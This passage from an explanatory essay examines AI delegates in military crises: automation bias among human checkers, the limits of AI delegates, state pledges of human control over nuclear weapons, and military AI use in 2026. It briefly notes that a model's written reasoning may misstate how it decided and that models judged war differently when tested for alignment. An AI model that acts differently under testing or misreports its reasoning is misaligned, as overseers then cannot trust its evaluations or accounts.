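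|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were much less likely to follow bad advice. Their training may explain this, but they also did better in the practice rounds and took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that rejecting good advice was the more common error. That may be an overstatement, because the analysis seems to count rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. About 44 percent of the cadets' five easier rounds had AI advice, which would be roughly 519 rounds, and the analysis includes 516.

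Making an AI delegate more accurate can also make the people who check it less careful. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a delegate is wrong in 10 percent of its decisions and its checker catches 80 percent of the errors, leaving 2 percent of decisions wrong. If an improved delegate is wrong in only 2 percent of its decisions, but its checker becomes less careful and catches only 30 percent of the errors, 1.4 percent of decisions are still wrong. Uncaught errors have fallen by less than a third even though the delegate makes one-fifth as many errors.

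Checking an AI delegate in a crisis would probably be harder than checking an aircraft's wings, because there may be no picture that shows whether a rival is bluffing. Rautenbach argues that researchers have little good data on how leaders would use AI advice in a crisis, and recommends wargames that vary whether players have it. He also mentions reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds checking targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. He calls the reports largely unverified, and Kahn and colleagues think they were probably wrong.

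### What delegates might do better

Supporters of delegation can answer that an AI delegate would avoid some human faults. It doesn't get tired during a long crisis. It can keep a full record of its information and actions, whereas many crucial conversations in July 1914 left no record. It can also spend the equivalent of months working through a rival's possible motives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that delegation could make decisions more rational.

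Each advantage has limits. League and Dawson warn that models have trouble with long-term memory and are especially prone to invent facts over long periods of play, so a delegate's judgement might also deteriorate in a long crisis, though in a different way from a human's. A model's written reasoning may be an inaccurate account of how it reached a decision, which makes the record less useful to an inquiry. Studying a rival at length does not guarantee a good forecast either, as the errors in Payne's tournament showed.

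Ease of testing may be an AI delegate's most valuable advantage. AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, so a delegate could face more simulated crises in a week than any president will face in a lifetime. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. The test itself may also change the result, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin sees more promise in uses such as planning and predictive maintenance, and would keep human judgement for critical decisions.

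### People as the main danger

AI Frontiers argues that the attention to AI delegates is misplaced, because no government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the decision, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. Most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance, so the military has little need for AI to find them. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions.

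On this view, AI raises the risk of war by making people's decisions worse. It drives an arms race, creates new ways to deceive leaders and leaves them less time to respond. AI Frontiers compares today's belief that AI rewards whoever strikes first with the faith in offensive warfare before 1914.

The argument is persuasive about nuclear launch, although the Soviet Union automated part of its retaliation, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It is less persuasive about smaller decisions, because an AI delegate that manages a blockade or negotiates a ceasefire could create a situation in which a nuclear strike seems necessary to a leader, even if the leader makes the final choice.

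The leaders a delegate would replace would also choose it and write its instructions. This is a problem for supporters of delegates, who could argue that if people are the main danger, there is more to gain from replacing them.

### Commitments and military use in late 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

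| State | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in nuclear weapons |
| China | November 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons systems stay under human control |
| Britain | June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
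| France | August 2022, noted again in 2026 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |

The factsheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea. The other states have not agreed on definitions, and the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. The American and French wording covers both a decision and the information behind it, so it could apply to an AI adviser. India's wording might allow a leader to approve whatever an AI system recommended.

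Rules for other weapons are also unsettled. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that nations at UN talks in November committed to developing regulations for autonomous weapons by 2028. CNA's report under the same title (2026) says that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened the agreement and left open whether any rules would be binding.

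The best-documented military AI system is the American Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets. In earlier use, 20 people working with Maven performed about as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 had during the Iraq war. American forces reportedly relied on it heavily in the 2026 war with Iran, when they struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. Kahn and colleagues describe Maven as a combination of computer vision, machine learning and data integration, not as a language model. It is meant to inform commanders, who then decide.

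Public accounts of military language models are less specific. Jensen and colleagues say that defence and national security work is starting to use these models, and AI Frontiers says that militaries are adding civilian models to their systems. Neither describes a model acting as a leader's delegate in a crisis. Payne expects AI to become more involved in selecting targets, assessing escalation and communicating during crises, rather than in authorising a nuclear launch.
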